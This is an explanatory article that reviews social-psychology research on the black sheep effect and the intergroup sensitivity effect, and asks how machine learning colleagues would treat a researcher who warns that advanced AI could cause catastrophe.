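# The black sheep effect and machine learning researchers who warn of catastrophe

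## What makes a machine learning researcher an in-group dissenter?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Some of the people who use it to build today's AI systems say that more advanced versions could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many of their colleagues disagree. Social psychologists have two well-known but opposing findings about how groups treat members who speak against them.

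Suppose a researcher has trained large models for ten years and then says in public that the next generation might kill a great many people. She knows how the models work and how often they surprise their makers, which a politician making the same claim probably doesn't. She also has little obvious reason to want the claim to be true, since her career depends on the field. Her colleagues should therefore take the warning better from her than from an outsider. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect, in which people receive the same criticism of their group better when it comes from a member.

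But she is also telling the world that her colleagues' work is dangerous, and her membership arguably makes that worse. Her colleagues can't dismiss her as ignorant as easily as they could an outsider, and journalists will quote her because she is a machine learning researcher. On this reasoning, her colleagues should resent her more than they resent the politician. This is the black sheep effect, in which a group judges its own deviant member more harshly than an equally deviant outsider.

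People can believe someone more and like her less at the same time. Which effect appears depends on what she did, whether her audience counts her as a member of the group, and what the psychologist measures.

### Why a field's reputation feels personal

Both predictions assume that researchers care about their field's reputation as if it were partly their own. The usual explanation is social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner (1979) set out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*. They define social identity as the part of a person's self-image that comes from the groups they see themselves as belonging to. They assume that people want to think well of themselves. A group's reputation affects how its members see themselves, and that reputation is always relative to some other group. So people want the group they identify with (the in-group) to compare well with some relevant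 group that they don't belong to (an out-group). If it compares badly, they try either to move to a better group or to improve their own.

The theory grew out of experiments in which Tajfel and his collaborators sorted people into two groups on a trivial pretext and asked each of them to divide money between pairs of other participants. Participants knew the others only by a code number and a group label, and they could not award money to themselves. They still favoured their own group, and many accepted less money for it if that widened its lead over the other group. The favouritism persisted in one version where the experimenters told participants that the assignment was random.

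Members of a research field share much more than that, including years of training and jargon, so it would be surprising if they cared less about their group. But they probably care about some slights more than others. Tajfel and Turner describe a study in which 144 male undergraduates worked in groups of three on a discussion task, presented as a test of verbal intelligence, and then rated their own group's work against another's. Arts students, who thought verbal intelligence mattered for people like them, favoured their own group more than science students did. By the same logic, machine learning researchers might mind being told that their work endangers everyone alive much more than being told that their papers are dull.

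Psychologists have largely abandoned the theory's claim that favourable comparisons raise a member's own self-esteem, because they never found the evidence for it, according to Jetten's encyclopedia entry *Social Identity* (2025). Predicting how a group will treat a dissenter doesn't require this claim, only that people care about the image and rules of groups they identify with, whatever the reason.

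A later extension, called subjective group dynamics, accounts for the role of rules. According to *Norm violators as threats and opportunities* (Levine and Marques, 2016), members want their group to compare well with others and want its rules to be the right ones. A member who flouts the rules threatens both wishes. The others can repair the damage by downgrading that person or by praising members who conform.

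### Norms, deviants and effect sizes

A person's in-group depends on the situation. For a chemist at a chemistry conference, physicists are an out-group. If the government proposes to cut research funding, the same chemist may see physicists as part of the in-group and the finance ministry as the out-group.

A norm is a rule or standard that a group's members understand and that guides their behaviour without the force of law. Descriptive norms concern what most members do or believe. For example, most machine learning researchers post their papers online before a conference has accepted them. Injunctive norms concern what members think the others approve of, such as giving credit to earlier work. The two can differ, for instance when many people privately hold a view but assume that their colleagues would disapprove of it.

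Levine and Marques define deviance as behaviour that challenges a norm about how group members should think, feel or act. Their examples include cheating on a group task, dissenting on a matter of opinion and exposing misconduct to outsiders. The term does not imply blame, so a researcher who refuses to fudge data in a laboratory where everybody else does it is also a deviant.

The last piece of vocabulary is statistical. An effect size called *d* expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely individual scores scatter:

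*d* = (average of one set − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people rate two critics for likeability on a seven-point scale. The outsider averages 4.0, the insider averages 3.5, and the standard deviation is 1. The effect size, *d*, is then 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about three in ten of the insider's ratings would still be above the outsider's average. So even with a black sheep effect of this size, many colleagues could still like the insider.

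### Breaking a norm, criticising the group, leaving it

People call someone a dissenter for breaking a group's norms, criticising the group, or leaving it. A researcher who warns about AI may be a dissenter in any or all of these senses.

Suppose a researcher gives a conference talk on human extinction, and the audience thinks that serious scientists don't speculate about such things. She has broken a norm about what is fit to discuss, but she hasn't accused anyone. If she instead says that the leading laboratories are reckless, she is an internal critic, a member who says that the group itself is doing something wrong. Whether she has also broken a norm depends on the group. *Deviant but desirable* proposes that some groups define themselves by the variety of their members' opinions, and that such groups are less likely to reject a member who disagrees with the majority, because members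 expect each other to disagree. Scientists like to describe themselves this way. If the description is true of machine learning researchers, they may not see a colleague's criticism as deviant at all, in which case the black sheep effect would not apply.

A researcher can also resign silently and take up unrelated work. Travaglino, Abrams and colleagues (2014), in *How Groups React to Disloyalty in the Context of Intergroup Competition*, tested whether it matters where the leaver goes. In their second experiment, they recruited 100 people in India online and told them, based on a sham test, that they were either "inductive" or "deductive" thinkers. Each participant then watched four members of one of these groups solve a logic puzzle in a chat room. Near the end, one member left. Some participants learned that this person had joined the rival group, while others learned only that the person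 had left. Participants then rated the leaver and a member who had stayed.

Participants rated the person who stayed higher than those who left, at 5.47 against 3.64 on a seven-point scale. Going by the standard errors that Travaglino and colleagues report, this is a very large effect (*d* of about 2). Participants were harsher on a leaver from their own group than on one from the other group when the leaver had joined the rival, but group membership made no detectable difference when the person had merely left. A third experiment, in which 80 Americans imagined the same thing happening in a real group of their own, gave the same pattern.

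These studies are small, and the key comparison is less certain than the headline gap. Travaglino and colleagues dropped 25 of the 100 participants in the second experiment because they misreported whether the leaver had joined the other side. Among the rest, the difference between own-group and other-group defectors had a *p*-value of .027, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 3 times in 100. Nobody in the chat room criticised anybody, so the result is about disloyalty and applies to warnings only by analogy. Still, the analogy suggests checking whether former colleagues of the researchers who resigned from AI companies in 2026 thought they had simply left or had joined an opponent. Those colleagues might see a campaign to halt AI development as an opponent, but they probably wouldn't see a university that way.

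All of this describes how colleagues see the act, but the dissenter may see it differently. *Loyal Deviance* reports four studies of people who disagree with their own groups. Strongly committed members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm them personally. So a researcher who warns of catastrophe may be among the most committed members of the field.

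A researcher who dissents may be loyal to her field without her colleagues noticing. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) surveyed 89 dissenters, American Republicans who supported the Democrat Kamala Harris in the 2024 presidential election, along with 340 Republicans who supported Donald Trump and 294 Democrats. The first survey was six weeks before the vote, and they surveyed as many people as they could again one week before it and two weeks after it. The Trump supporters saw the dissenters as less loyal, less typically Republican and more likely to defect than the dissenters saw themselves. On a warmth scale from −100 to 100, the Trump supporters' feelings towards the dissenters were about −52 in Loustau and Young's model, compared with +40 for the Democrats' feelings towards them and +62 for the dissenters' feelings towards fellow dissenters.

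Many of the dissenting Republicans' leaders said that they were putting country before party, which resembles a researcher's claim to put humanity before her field. Six weeks before the election, Trump supporters who accepted this defence felt warmer towards the dissenters, but one week before, those who accepted it felt slightly colder. A higher loyalty may excuse dissent only until the contest is near, though this was one election, and about a quarter of the Trump supporters had dropped out between the two surveys. Voting for the other party's candidate is also a much clearer defection than most warnings about AI.

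### Who the colleagues are

Machine learning has no membership list. By Tajfel and Turner's criterion, people belong to a large group when they define themselves as members and others define them as members too. By that standard, the machine learning community includes at least three overlapping populations.

University researchers include professors, postdocs and many doctoral students, who build their reputations by publishing at conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML. Company researchers train the largest models. They publish less of what they know, and their pay, and often the value of their shares, depends on their employer's success. Safety specialists study how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. They work at universities, companies and non-profit institutes. Many trained in machine learning, but some came from mathematics or philosophy. People move between these groups, and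 a fair number belong to two at once.

The same person can be an insider to one audience and an outsider to another. A newspaper reader would call a safety specialist at a large AI company an AI insider. An engineer at the company who is trying to ship a product may think of her as one of the safety people, and a university theorist may see her as a company employee whose claims nobody can check. A professor who has never trained a large model is a central figure at academic conferences, but the people who run large training jobs may see the professor as an outsider.

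A warning can also change whether the researcher counts as a member. Levine and Marques recount an old analysis by the psychologist Leon Festinger, who argued that a group and a member with a deviant opinion can settle their disagreement if either side moves towards the other. If neither does, the group can redraw its boundary to exclude the deviant. This recategorisation makes real cases hard to interpret. Colleagues who say that a critic "was never really a machine learning person" may be punishing a member, or they may have stopped seeing her as one. If they have stopped, she loses whatever extra credibility membership gave her, and the black sheep effect no longer applies because they are judging an outsider.

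Harsh treatment alone is weak evidence of either effect, because both are comparisons between insiders and outsiders. To show that a researcher was a black sheep, we need to know how the same colleagues would have treated an outsider who said the same thing, and real controversies rarely include such an outsider.

### Liking, belief and standing

Colleagues can respond to a warning in three largely independent ways. They can change how much they like the researcher who gave it, how probable they find the claim, and the researcher's standing, which covers jobs, funding, invitations to speak and the willingness of others to work with the researcher.

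In the chat-room experiments, Travaglino and colleagues asked participants how likeable, nice, generous and loyal each person was, and how mean-spirited, rude, devious and selfish. These ratings measure judgments of character and don't show whether participants thought the leaver's answer to the logic puzzle was any good. Similarly, a colleague might find a critic of AI development insufferable but still become more worried after hearing her, or be very fond of her and believe none of her warnings.

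Loyalty and warmth are measured separately, although they tend to move together. Loustau and Young asked people how warmly they felt towards the dissenting Republicans, and separately whether the dissenters were traitors to their party. Those who saw the dissenters as more loyal also felt warmer towards them, but perceived disloyalty could be either a cause of dislike or a result of it.

Standing is the easiest of the three to observe from outside, because dismissals and invitations leave records, but it depends heavily on who holds power. A tenured professor could lose most of her friends in the department and keep her salary, office and students, while a company researcher could lose her job within a week even if half her team privately agreed with her.

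## Are deviant members judged more harshly than outsiders?

Nearly all experiments on the black sheep effect measure liking. Participants learn that somebody has behaved badly and then rate that person's character. The work goes back to a 1988 study by the social psychologists José Marques, Vincent Yzerbyt and Jacques-Philippe Leyens, which made the effect known. Social identity theory led psychologists to expect people to favour members of their own group. Marques (1988), in *Categorização social, identidade social e homogeneidade de outgroup*, pointed out that this doesn't explain how people go on thinking well of their group when a member behaves undeniably badly, and proposed that they do so by turning against that member.

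### Belgian students and Belgian hooligans

In one of the 1988 experiments, Belgian students rated either a Belgian or a North African described as likeable, neutral or unlikeable. They rated the likeable Belgian above the likeable North African, but the unlikeable Belgian below the unlikeable North African. The traits described were equally typical of both groups, so stereotypes can't easily explain the result.

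Another experiment was based on a riot that supporters of an English football team started at the Heysel stadium in Brussels in May 1985, in which about 40 people died. The researchers asked Belgian students to imagine that the rioters had been Belgian, or that they had been German, and to rate them on traits that newspapers had used the next day. The students were harder on the Belgians whether or not they knew much about football. This result contradicts simple favouritism, which predicts kinder ratings for the Belgians. It also counts against a rival theory that people form more extreme opinions about things they know well, which predicts that students who followed football would be especially hard on the Belgians.

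The researchers also varied the rule that a person had kept or broken. Some participants judged behaviour that mattered only to their own group, while others judged behaviour that mattered equally to both groups. The black sheep effect appeared only when the rule was specific to the participants' own group. When it applied to both groups, participants rated members and outsiders about the same. This result matters for interpreting later failures to find the effect.

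Marques and Yzerbyt ran a companion study in which law students listened to short speeches and rated the speakers' ability. In one experiment, each student heard two good speeches or two bad ones, and believed that one speaker studied law and the other French. In a second experiment, each student heard one good and one bad speech, both from law students or both from outsiders. In both experiments, the students judged a bad speech more harshly, and a good one more kindly, when they thought a law student had given it. They still rated law students as better speakers overall than outsiders. So they condemned the bad speaker without thinking less of law students, as Marques's answer to the puzzle would lead us to expect.

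### Loyalty or disappointment?

Marques and other psychologists later developed this answer into the theory of subjective group dynamics. An experiment by Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2001), in *Protecting the Ingroup*, is a convenient example of how this is supposed to work, because its participants were judging their own future profession. They were 63 psychology students, and one of the people they read about was a psychotherapist who interrupts his patients and mixes up their records. According to the theory, a student's reaction goes roughly like this:

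1. She thinks of herself as a psychologist, so some of her good opinion of herself depends on psychologists being good at their work.
2. The therapist has broken a rule about how psychologists ought to behave. A careless plumber would not reflect on her, but this man does.
3. She can't throw him out of the profession, and she can't pretend that he did well.
4. She therefore rates him very badly and decides that he isn't a typical psychologist. Coull and colleagues call this symbolic exclusion.
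5. He no longer spoils her picture of psychologists, and by condemning him she has reaffirmed the rule he broke.

Students who identified strongly with psychologists judged the bad therapist more harshly than the other students did. Coull and colleagues also played a recording about Andorra while the students read, and tested them on it afterwards. The scores indicated that, relative to the good therapists, strong identifiers put more mental effort into reading about the bad therapist than weak identifiers did. This fits the idea that strong identifiers were working out how to exclude him. But the students never read about a bad practitioner from another profession, so the experiment can't show that they were harsher on a member of their own group than on an outsider.

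Other findings also fit the theory. Coull and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants downgraded a deviant member much more when they had to answer to their own group for their ratings than when they had to answer to the other group. If that carries over to machine learning, a researcher might be harsher about a colleague's warning on a conference panel than over dinner with a friend from another field. *Perceived Entitativity and the Black-Sheep Effect* (Lewis and Sherman, 2010) cites work in which the effect weakened when participants could first reclassify the deviant as a non-member.

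Lewis and Sherman also tested whether it matters how tightly knit the group is. They recruited 53 American students who each belonged to a fraternity or sorority and to a large lecture section of introductory psychology. Each student rated two essays, one supposedly by a member of their own fraternity or sorority and one by a member of another, or one from their own lecture section and one from another. The essays were either well written or full of errors. Students judged good writers more favorably and poor writers more harshly when the writers belonged to their own fraternity or sorority, but sharing a lecture section made no such difference. A worldwide research field is probably less tightly knit than a fraternity but more so than a lecture section. By this logic, people in a dissenter's own laboratory would be more likely to treat her as a black sheep than strangers who publish at the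 same conferences.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on loyalty, is expectancy violation: people may just be more disappointed by bad behaviour from someone they expected better of. In one of the experiments behind this idea, White participants judged job applicants who came across as unskilful, and rated the White ones lower than otherwise identical Black ones. This resembles a black sheep effect, but when two of the same researchers later repeated the experiment and included Black participants, they too showed a similar pattern, although the White applicants were not members of their group. The explanation was that both sets of participants held the same stereotype, expected more of White applicants, and marked them down for falling short.

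Suppose a machine learning professor and a politician make the same badly argued claim about the end of the world. A chemist with no stake in machine learning might think worse of the professor than of the politician, because professors ought to argue better. Expectancy violation predicts that the professor's colleagues will react as the chemist does, while subjective group dynamics predicts that they will judge the professor more harshly than the chemist does. An experiment with only colleagues as participants can't distinguish the two explanations.

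Both explanations could also be true. In *Black sheep and expectancy violation* (1999), Biernat, Vescio and Billings had White participants play a game alongside a Black or White partner. When the team failed and the partner had played badly, participants rated White partners more harshly than Black ones, especially if the participants identified strongly with being White. Biernat and her co-authors suggested that identifying with a group makes people expect more of its members, so a member's failure puts them in a worse mood and they give lower ratings.

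### What the pooled experiments found

*Explaining Extremity in Evaluation of Group Members* (Bettencourt, Manning and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of experiments published up to 2009 in which people judged individuals from different groups on identical information. The information ranged from CVs to court records, and most of the experimenters had not set out to test any of the theories above. To test subjective group dynamics, Bettencourt and colleagues sorted 536 effect sizes from 136 studies by whether the information about the person was good, bad or neutral, and by whether the person had broken a group norm. They subtracted the outsider's rating from the member's, so a negative *d* means that the member was rated worse.

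| Information about the person | Broke a norm? | *d*, member minus outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | −0.61 |
| Neutral | Yes | −0.72 |
| Positive | Yes | 0.00 |
| Negative | No | No reliable difference |
| Neutral | No | +0.20 |
| Positive | No | +0.03 |

People rated members more harshly than outsiders only when the members had broken a norm and done nothing obviously good; being bad at something was not enough. There was no sign of the other half of the 1988 pattern, in which people praise good members more than good outsiders.

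A *d* of −0.61 is moderately large. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a random rating of an outsider will be higher than a random rating of a member who broke the same norm about two times in three. With no effect, it would be higher half the time. The pooled studies therefore suggest a definite penalty for members, though many people still rate the member higher.

The neutral row is probably the most relevant to warnings about AI. Bettencourt and colleagues counted information as neutral if it was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Their examples include advice to seek help with learning, which might sound helpful or critical, and a student who dislikes science. Believing that AI could kill everyone is more like these than like starting a riot or losing patients' records. Colleagues may think the belief is wrong or embarrassing, but holding it isn't misconduct. If the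 field has a norm against voicing it, the warning belongs in the row with the largest penalty.

This is a fairly loose inference from the coding scheme. Bettencourt and colleagues did not report unwelcome opinions separately, and the neutral category also includes cases such as job applicants with good skills and no experience. A warning may also criticize the group, which could affect judgments differently. Reiman and Killoran tested this possibility by comparing the black sheep and intergroup sensitivity effects directly.

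The same analysis gave little support to expectancy violation, which predicts that people will be especially harsh when bad behaviour contradicts a good stereotype. For negative information, the differences were −0.04 and −0.02, effectively zero. With neutral information, people did rate those who didn't fit their group's stereotype a little lower, by 0.17 for low-status groups and 0.11 for high-status ones, though the difference for high-status groups was not quite statistically significant. Both are much smaller than the 0.72 for breaking a norm. Most of the people being judged contradicted a stereotype only mildly, so a shocking contradiction might have a larger effect. The stereotypes also concerned high- and low-status groups, such as races or sexes, and may be a poor guide to what people expect of a professor.

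The failure of one explanation doesn't prove the other. Bettencourt and colleagues could not check whether people gave harsh ratings to protect their group, because only a few of the experiments had measured this motive.

### Six experiments that found nothing

In *Group Membership and Deviance Punishment*, Bonetto, Carsel and colleagues (2023) reported six experiments from France and the United States with 1,132 participants in all. They found no sign that people judge deviant members more harshly than deviant outsiders. The combined effect size was *d* = −0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.06.

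Three of the experiments were American and closely resembled the Heysel study. Participants read a fake newspaper article about a fight between basketball fans at the 2016 Olympics. In the article, either American fans or foreign ones (Australians in two experiments and Russians in the other) had started the fight. Participants said how warmly they felt towards the culprits, how much they blamed them, how much punishment the culprits deserved, and how large a fine they should pay, up to $1,000. In two of the experiments, Bonetto and colleagues confirmed that participants thought the culprits had behaved worse than the other side. But the culprits' nationality made little difference to participants' judgements.

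The French experiments were about attitudes. In one, students read a homophobic person's answers to a questionnaire. This person was either 21, like the students, or 50. The other two experiments described someone who rarely changes their mind after a conversation because they always feel they are right. This person was French or Belgian in one experiment, and a 21-year-old student or a 50-year-old employee in the other.

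The confidence interval is probably too narrow. Its width is about what one would get if different people had answered each of the 17 measures, but the American participants answered four questions each. An interval based on the actual number of people would be nearly twice as wide. It would still not come close to −0.61, and a second analysis that accounted for the repeated measures also found no effect. According to Bonetto and colleagues' sensitivity figures, even the smallest experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of about 0.5.

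A better reason for caution is that Bonetto and colleagues did not preregister the experiments, meaning that they didn't publicly commit to a design and analysis beforehand. The paper also appeared as a "file-drawer report", a format for results that might otherwise have gone unpublished. Failed studies can be selectively reported just as successful ones can, although the researchers state that they reported every study. They also point out that they tested only half of the black sheep effect, since none of their experiments included well-behaved members and outsiders for comparison. This matters less here, because they did test whether deviant members are judged more harshly than deviant outsiders, which is the half that would hurt a dissenter.

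More seriously, they did not check how much most participants cared about the group. A French 21-year-old may feel no particular solidarity with other 21-year-olds. But in the two American experiments that did measure national identification, participants who felt more American were no more likely to show the effect.

### Harsh ratings don't always lead to harsh treatment

*Reactions to Ingroup and Outgroup Deviants* (Rullo, Presaghi and Livi, 2015) tested what people do when they can retaliate against a deviant instead of just rating them as hostile on a questionnaire. Italian students came to a laboratory in groups of four and played a reaction-time game in which the winner of each round blasted the loser with noise. The experimenter asked everyone not to use the loudest settings. A computer simulated the opponents, and one of them used the loudest settings anyway. Participants believed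 that this opponent was studying either the same subject as they were or a different one.

Participants rated the rule-breaker more negatively when that person supposedly studied their own subject (7.7) than when the person was an outsider (6.8). But they didn't retaliate with louder noise. The average noise setting was 5.25 against a student of their own subject and 5.50 against an outsider, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

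The game is weak evidence that the black sheep effect changes only people's judgments and not their actions, because participants could answer a very loud blast with another only by breaking the same rule. Rullo and colleagues expected people to hold back for this reason. The sample was also small, at 49 students. One of the five rating scales measured how unexpected the opponent's behaviour was, so some of the harsher rating could reflect surprise.

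Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, ran much larger experiments and found the opposite of a black sheep effect. They recruited 1,667 Americans, 1,259 of whom met the inclusion criteria, to play a game in which a partner chose either a fair or a selfish split of a dollar. Some participants could then cut the partner's pay, while others could refuse to play with that partner again. In one experiment the groups were arbitrary teams named after cats and owls, and in the other they were based on views about abortion.

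Participants punished outsiders more than members of their own group. In the abortion experiment, they docked an opponent's pay 42% of the time and an ally's 29% of the time. But they were about equally willing to drop an opponent (47%) or an ally (44%) as a partner. Loustau and colleagues suggest that people punish partly to enforce norms and strengthen their group, but choose partners in their own interest, so they mostly care whether the partner treated them fairly.

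Neither side of the abortion debate defines itself by how it divides money, so this result doesn't refute subjective group dynamics, but it does count against any general rule that people judge members of their own group more harshly. People seem to be more lenient toward their own members for ordinary selfishness. The result on partners also hints at a dissenter's standing, since much of a research career depends on whether others will work with you. If scientists choose collaborators the way these players chose partners, they may consider whether a colleague is useful and fair before whether she has embarrassed the field. They may well not choose that way, because the players were strangers who lost nothing by switching partners, while scientists who collaborate with a controversial colleague may risk their own reputations.

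### Small samples or the wrong norms?

A pooled effect of −0.61 and a replication effect of −0.01 can't both be good estimates of the same thing. Either the older studies overestimated the effect, or Bonetto and colleagues tested for it in conditions where it doesn't appear.

There is good reason to suspect that published studies exaggerate the effect. Bonetto and colleagues point to early experiments that divided 66 or even 37 people among four groups, and to another that compared two groups with 28 people in total. With 14 people in each group, a difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if *d* is at least about 0.78. So if journals mainly publish significant results, most published studies of this size will report a large effect, even if the true effect is small. Researchers who use those effects to decide how many participants they need will then recruit too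 few, and their studies will have the same problem.

Bettencourt and colleagues checked for publication bias by plotting each effect against the precision of its study. The plot was symmetrical, whereas it should have been lopsided if small studies with disappointing results were missing. This is only partly reassuring, because the plot combined all 536 effects, including many from research on hiring or race that was not testing for the black sheep effect. Combining them could easily hide bias among the studies of norm-breaking members, which produced the −0.61 and −0.72.

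Defenders of the effect can argue that the replications used norms that don't define the groups. Bonetto and colleagues chose their attitudes from survey data showing that around nine in ten French people support the freedom of gay people to live as they wish, and that a similar share value modesty at least a little. The data show that these norms are popular in France, but not that the French see them as distinctively French, or that students think modesty separates them from 50-year-olds. In the 1988 experiments, members and outsiders got the same ratings when a norm applied to both groups. If the norms in the French experiments also applied to both groups, the results are what Marques would have predicted.

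This defence works less well for the basketball fans. A norm against starting fights at sporting events is no more American than Australian, but it isn't especially Belgian either, and the Heysel study did find an effect. The Heysel riot killed about 40 people, so perhaps a brawl is too minor to shame a nation. The fraternity experiment raises a similar problem. Good spelling isn't a norm particular to fraternities, yet a badly written essay was enough to turn their members against the writer. If the effect can appear for bad spelling but not for a brawl, the theory needs to specify more clearly which norms count. Otherwise its defenders can explain away any failure by saying afterwards that the norm was the wrong one.

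Two studies from New Zealand offer limited evidence on which norms matter. *Intragroup Judgements of Norm Violators Under the Threat of COVID-19* (Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter, 2026) asked 258 students in the first study and 196 in the second to rate fellow New Zealanders who had followed pandemic rules or ignored them, for instance by going to work while ill. On a nine-point scale, rule-breakers averaged about 4.4 in both studies, while rule-followers averaged 6.7 and 6.9. The students who most strongly believed that people *should* follow the rules, and that it was fine to criticise those who didn't, rated the two groups furthest apart. Students' beliefs about how many New Zealanders actually followed the rules did not predict the size of this gap, nor did being told that nine in ten people complied, or only two in ten. How strongly they identified as New Zealanders also made no difference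 once the researchers accounted for their other attitudes.

Everyone the students rated was a New Zealander, so the studies aren't clear evidence of the black sheep effect, although Sinclair-Thompson and Hunter present them that way. Without ratings of an Australian who also went to work ill, we can't tell whether the students were harsher on their own group, since people everywhere tend to dislike those who spread disease. The studies do suggest that evaluators go by what they think is right more than by what they think is common, although even their views of what is right explained only about 8 to 10% of the variation in ratings. If the same holds in machine learning, a researcher who believes that scientists shouldn't speculate about extinction might condemn a colleague who does so, even after learning from a survey that many others privately share the colleague's worry.

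On balance, the broad version of the black sheep effect, that people judge members of their own group more harshly than outsiders for any sort of bad behaviour, looks wrong. The largest experiments here found either no difference or leniency towards members. It is still plausible that committed members of a close group are harsher on a fellow member who breaks a rule they see as their own. The pooled evidence supports this narrower version, and the replications didn't really test it. But the supporting studies are mostly small, so the true effect is probably well below 0.6. If it were half that size, the outsider would get the higher rating in about 58 of every 100 random pairs instead of 67. A researcher who warned about AI could hardly detect a penalty that small from the reactions of a few dozen colleagues.

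## Why do groups accept criticism from a member that they reject from an outsider?

The deviants in most black sheep experiments had started a fight, written a bad essay or bungled their work, whereas a researcher who warns colleagues about AI is trying to convey a message. Psychologists study how groups respond to such messages by showing people a criticism of their own group and varying who supposedly made it.

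### Australians on Australia

Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002), in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, asked Australians to read a script in which either an Australian or a foreigner praised or criticised Australia. Readers tolerated criticism from the Australian surprisingly well, but became defensive when the same words came from the foreigner. University students reacted in the same way to criticism of university students. Hornsey and his colleagues called this the intergroup sensitivity effect.

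Adelman and Verkuyten (2019) point out in *Rules of engagement* that readers were equally open to praise from either speaker, so general dislike of foreigners doesn't explain the effect. In a further experiment, Hornsey and colleagues found that readers saw a member's criticism as more legitimate and more constructive, and that these perceptions drove the effect. An Australian who calls Australians racist has to go on living among them and presumably wants them to improve, whereas a foreigner might just enjoy criticizing them.

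In a 2004 study, Australians read an interview in which the speaker called them uncultured, intolerant of Asians and racist toward Aborigines. According to the University of Queensland press release *It’s ok if we say it, but no-one else can* (2004), most readers agreed when the speaker was Australian and only 5% strongly disagreed, but half strongly disagreed when the speaker was English. Readers also found the English critic less likeable.

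### Can experience replace membership?

*Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tested whether people accept criticism more readily from insiders because insiders know the group better. In two experiments, Australians were more defensive towards foreign critics than Australian ones, and foreigners who had lived in Australia for years got no better a hearing than those who had never visited. Readers' beliefs about whether the critic meant to be constructive statistically accounted for this greater defensiveness, but their beliefs about the critic's experience did not.

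In a third experiment, Hornsey and Imani found that a lack of experience could hurt a critic who was a member of the group, in this case an Australian. So a member may need some experience to get the benefit of the doubt, but an outsider can't get it through experience alone.

If machine learning researchers react the same way, a philosopher who spent five years in an AI laboratory would get little extra credit for criticising the field, while a machine learning professor who had never trained a large model might lose some credit. But the result may not apply as well to machine learning researchers, for two reasons. First, a philosopher who publishes at machine learning conferences for long enough more or less becomes a machine learning researcher, whereas a foreigner can live in Sydney for decades without others counting them as Australian. Second, Australians feel qualified to judge whether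 Australians are racist, but a claim about what a future AI system might do is partly technical, so colleagues have good reason to ask whether the speaker understands the technology.

Some evidence supports the second doubt. In two Dutch experiments on the refugee crisis, Adelman and Verkuyten found that people agreed more with critics who seemed well informed or constructive, and that both perceptions helped explain why people preferred criticism from within a group. This evidence is limited because the researchers measured these perceptions but did not manipulate them, and people may call a critic well informed because they already agree with him.

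### Paying to punish an outside critic

Thürmer and McCrea (2018), in *Beyond motivated reasoning*, ran five experiments with 787 participants to test whether people would give something up to punish an outside critic, beyond rating the critic harshly on a questionnaire. Participants paid more to punish outsiders than to punish members who made the same criticism. They also excluded outsiders from a pool of research subjects and rejected their offers in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Thürmer and McCrea report in *Outgroup criticism motivates hostile retribution* that outsiders who made neutral comments did not provoke this costly punishment.

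People will also take time away from another task to argue with an outsider's criticism. Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre (2019), in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, showed 118 University of Wyoming students a comment about the lack of culture and diversity among Wyoming students, supposedly written by either a fellow student or someone at a rival university in Colorado. Participants had five minutes in total to write a reply and then solve anagrams, so a longer reply left less time for the anagrams. On average, they wrote for 129 seconds and solved 3.7 anagrams when the critic was from Colorado, compared with 90 seconds and 5.2 anagrams when the critic was from Wyoming. About a fifth of the replies to the outsider attacked the critic personally, compared with 3% of the replies to the fellow student.

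Yet the two groups of students agreed with the comment to about the same extent. Across all five experiments, whether the critic belonged to the group had a moderate effect on personal attacks (*d* = 0.50) and a small one on agreement (*d* = 0.22). These differences are far smaller than the one in the Australian study. They suggest that a critic from inside the group avoids a good deal of hostility but is only slightly more persuasive than an outsider. When the experimenters offered a lottery ticket for each solved anagram, the difference in writing time shrank to *d* = 0.14, which could easily be due to chance.

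*Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* (Thürmer, McCrea and Beck, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 2,207 participants in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four short comments that described people from some country as difficult to work with. Two of the comments were about the participant's own country, one attributed to a compatriot and the other to a foreigner. Participants rated each comment and its writer, then decided how many lottery tickets the writer deserved, from 0 to 12. Participants themselves received five tickets plus half the number they gave the writer, so giving a writer nothing left them with six fewer tickets than giving the full 12.

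In all three countries, participants found criticism of their country less constructive and more threatening when it came from a foreigner than when it came from a compatriot. They were also angrier with the foreigner and awarded the foreigner fewer tickets. The overall effects were 0.32 for constructiveness and 0.20 for tickets. These figures come from the gap between each participant's own ratings, so they aren't strictly comparable with a *d* from a study in which different people rated each critic. If the gaps follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.32 means that about 63 in 100 participants found the compatriot's comment more constructive.

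The intergroup sensitivity effect has therefore fared better than the black sheep effect in large, preregistered tests, though it looks much smaller in them than in the 2004 study. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (2021), Thürmer and McCrea describe the classic studies as largely underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to measure the effect reliably. The evidence on punishment also comes mostly from one small team. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists only one for *Beyond motivated reasoning*. It succeeded, but the same two psychologists ran it.

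### Loyalty, or a rule about who may criticise?

Social identity theory suggests that an outsider's criticism threatens the group's image, and members defend that image by rejecting both the criticism and the critic. If so, people who care more about the group should show a stronger preference for criticism from a member over the same criticism from an outsider, and people who don't belong to the group should show no such preference.

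Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006), in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups*, tested the second prediction by showing criticisms of Australians to British participants, who had no national pride in Australia to defend. They too preferred the critic to be Australian. In another study, participants said directly that criticism from inside a group is more acceptable than criticism from outside. Sutton and colleagues concluded that people follow a social convention. Families often have a version of it, in which you can complain about your own brother but your friends can't.

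In a preregistered experiment by Thürmer and McCrea in 2021, uninvolved bystanders also paid to punish outside critics, and the effect was even larger among them than among members of the criticised group. Thürmer and McCrea had predicted that only people whose own group was under attack would pay. Defenders of the identity explanation could have argued the same, on the grounds that it is easy to express disapproval on a questionnaire.

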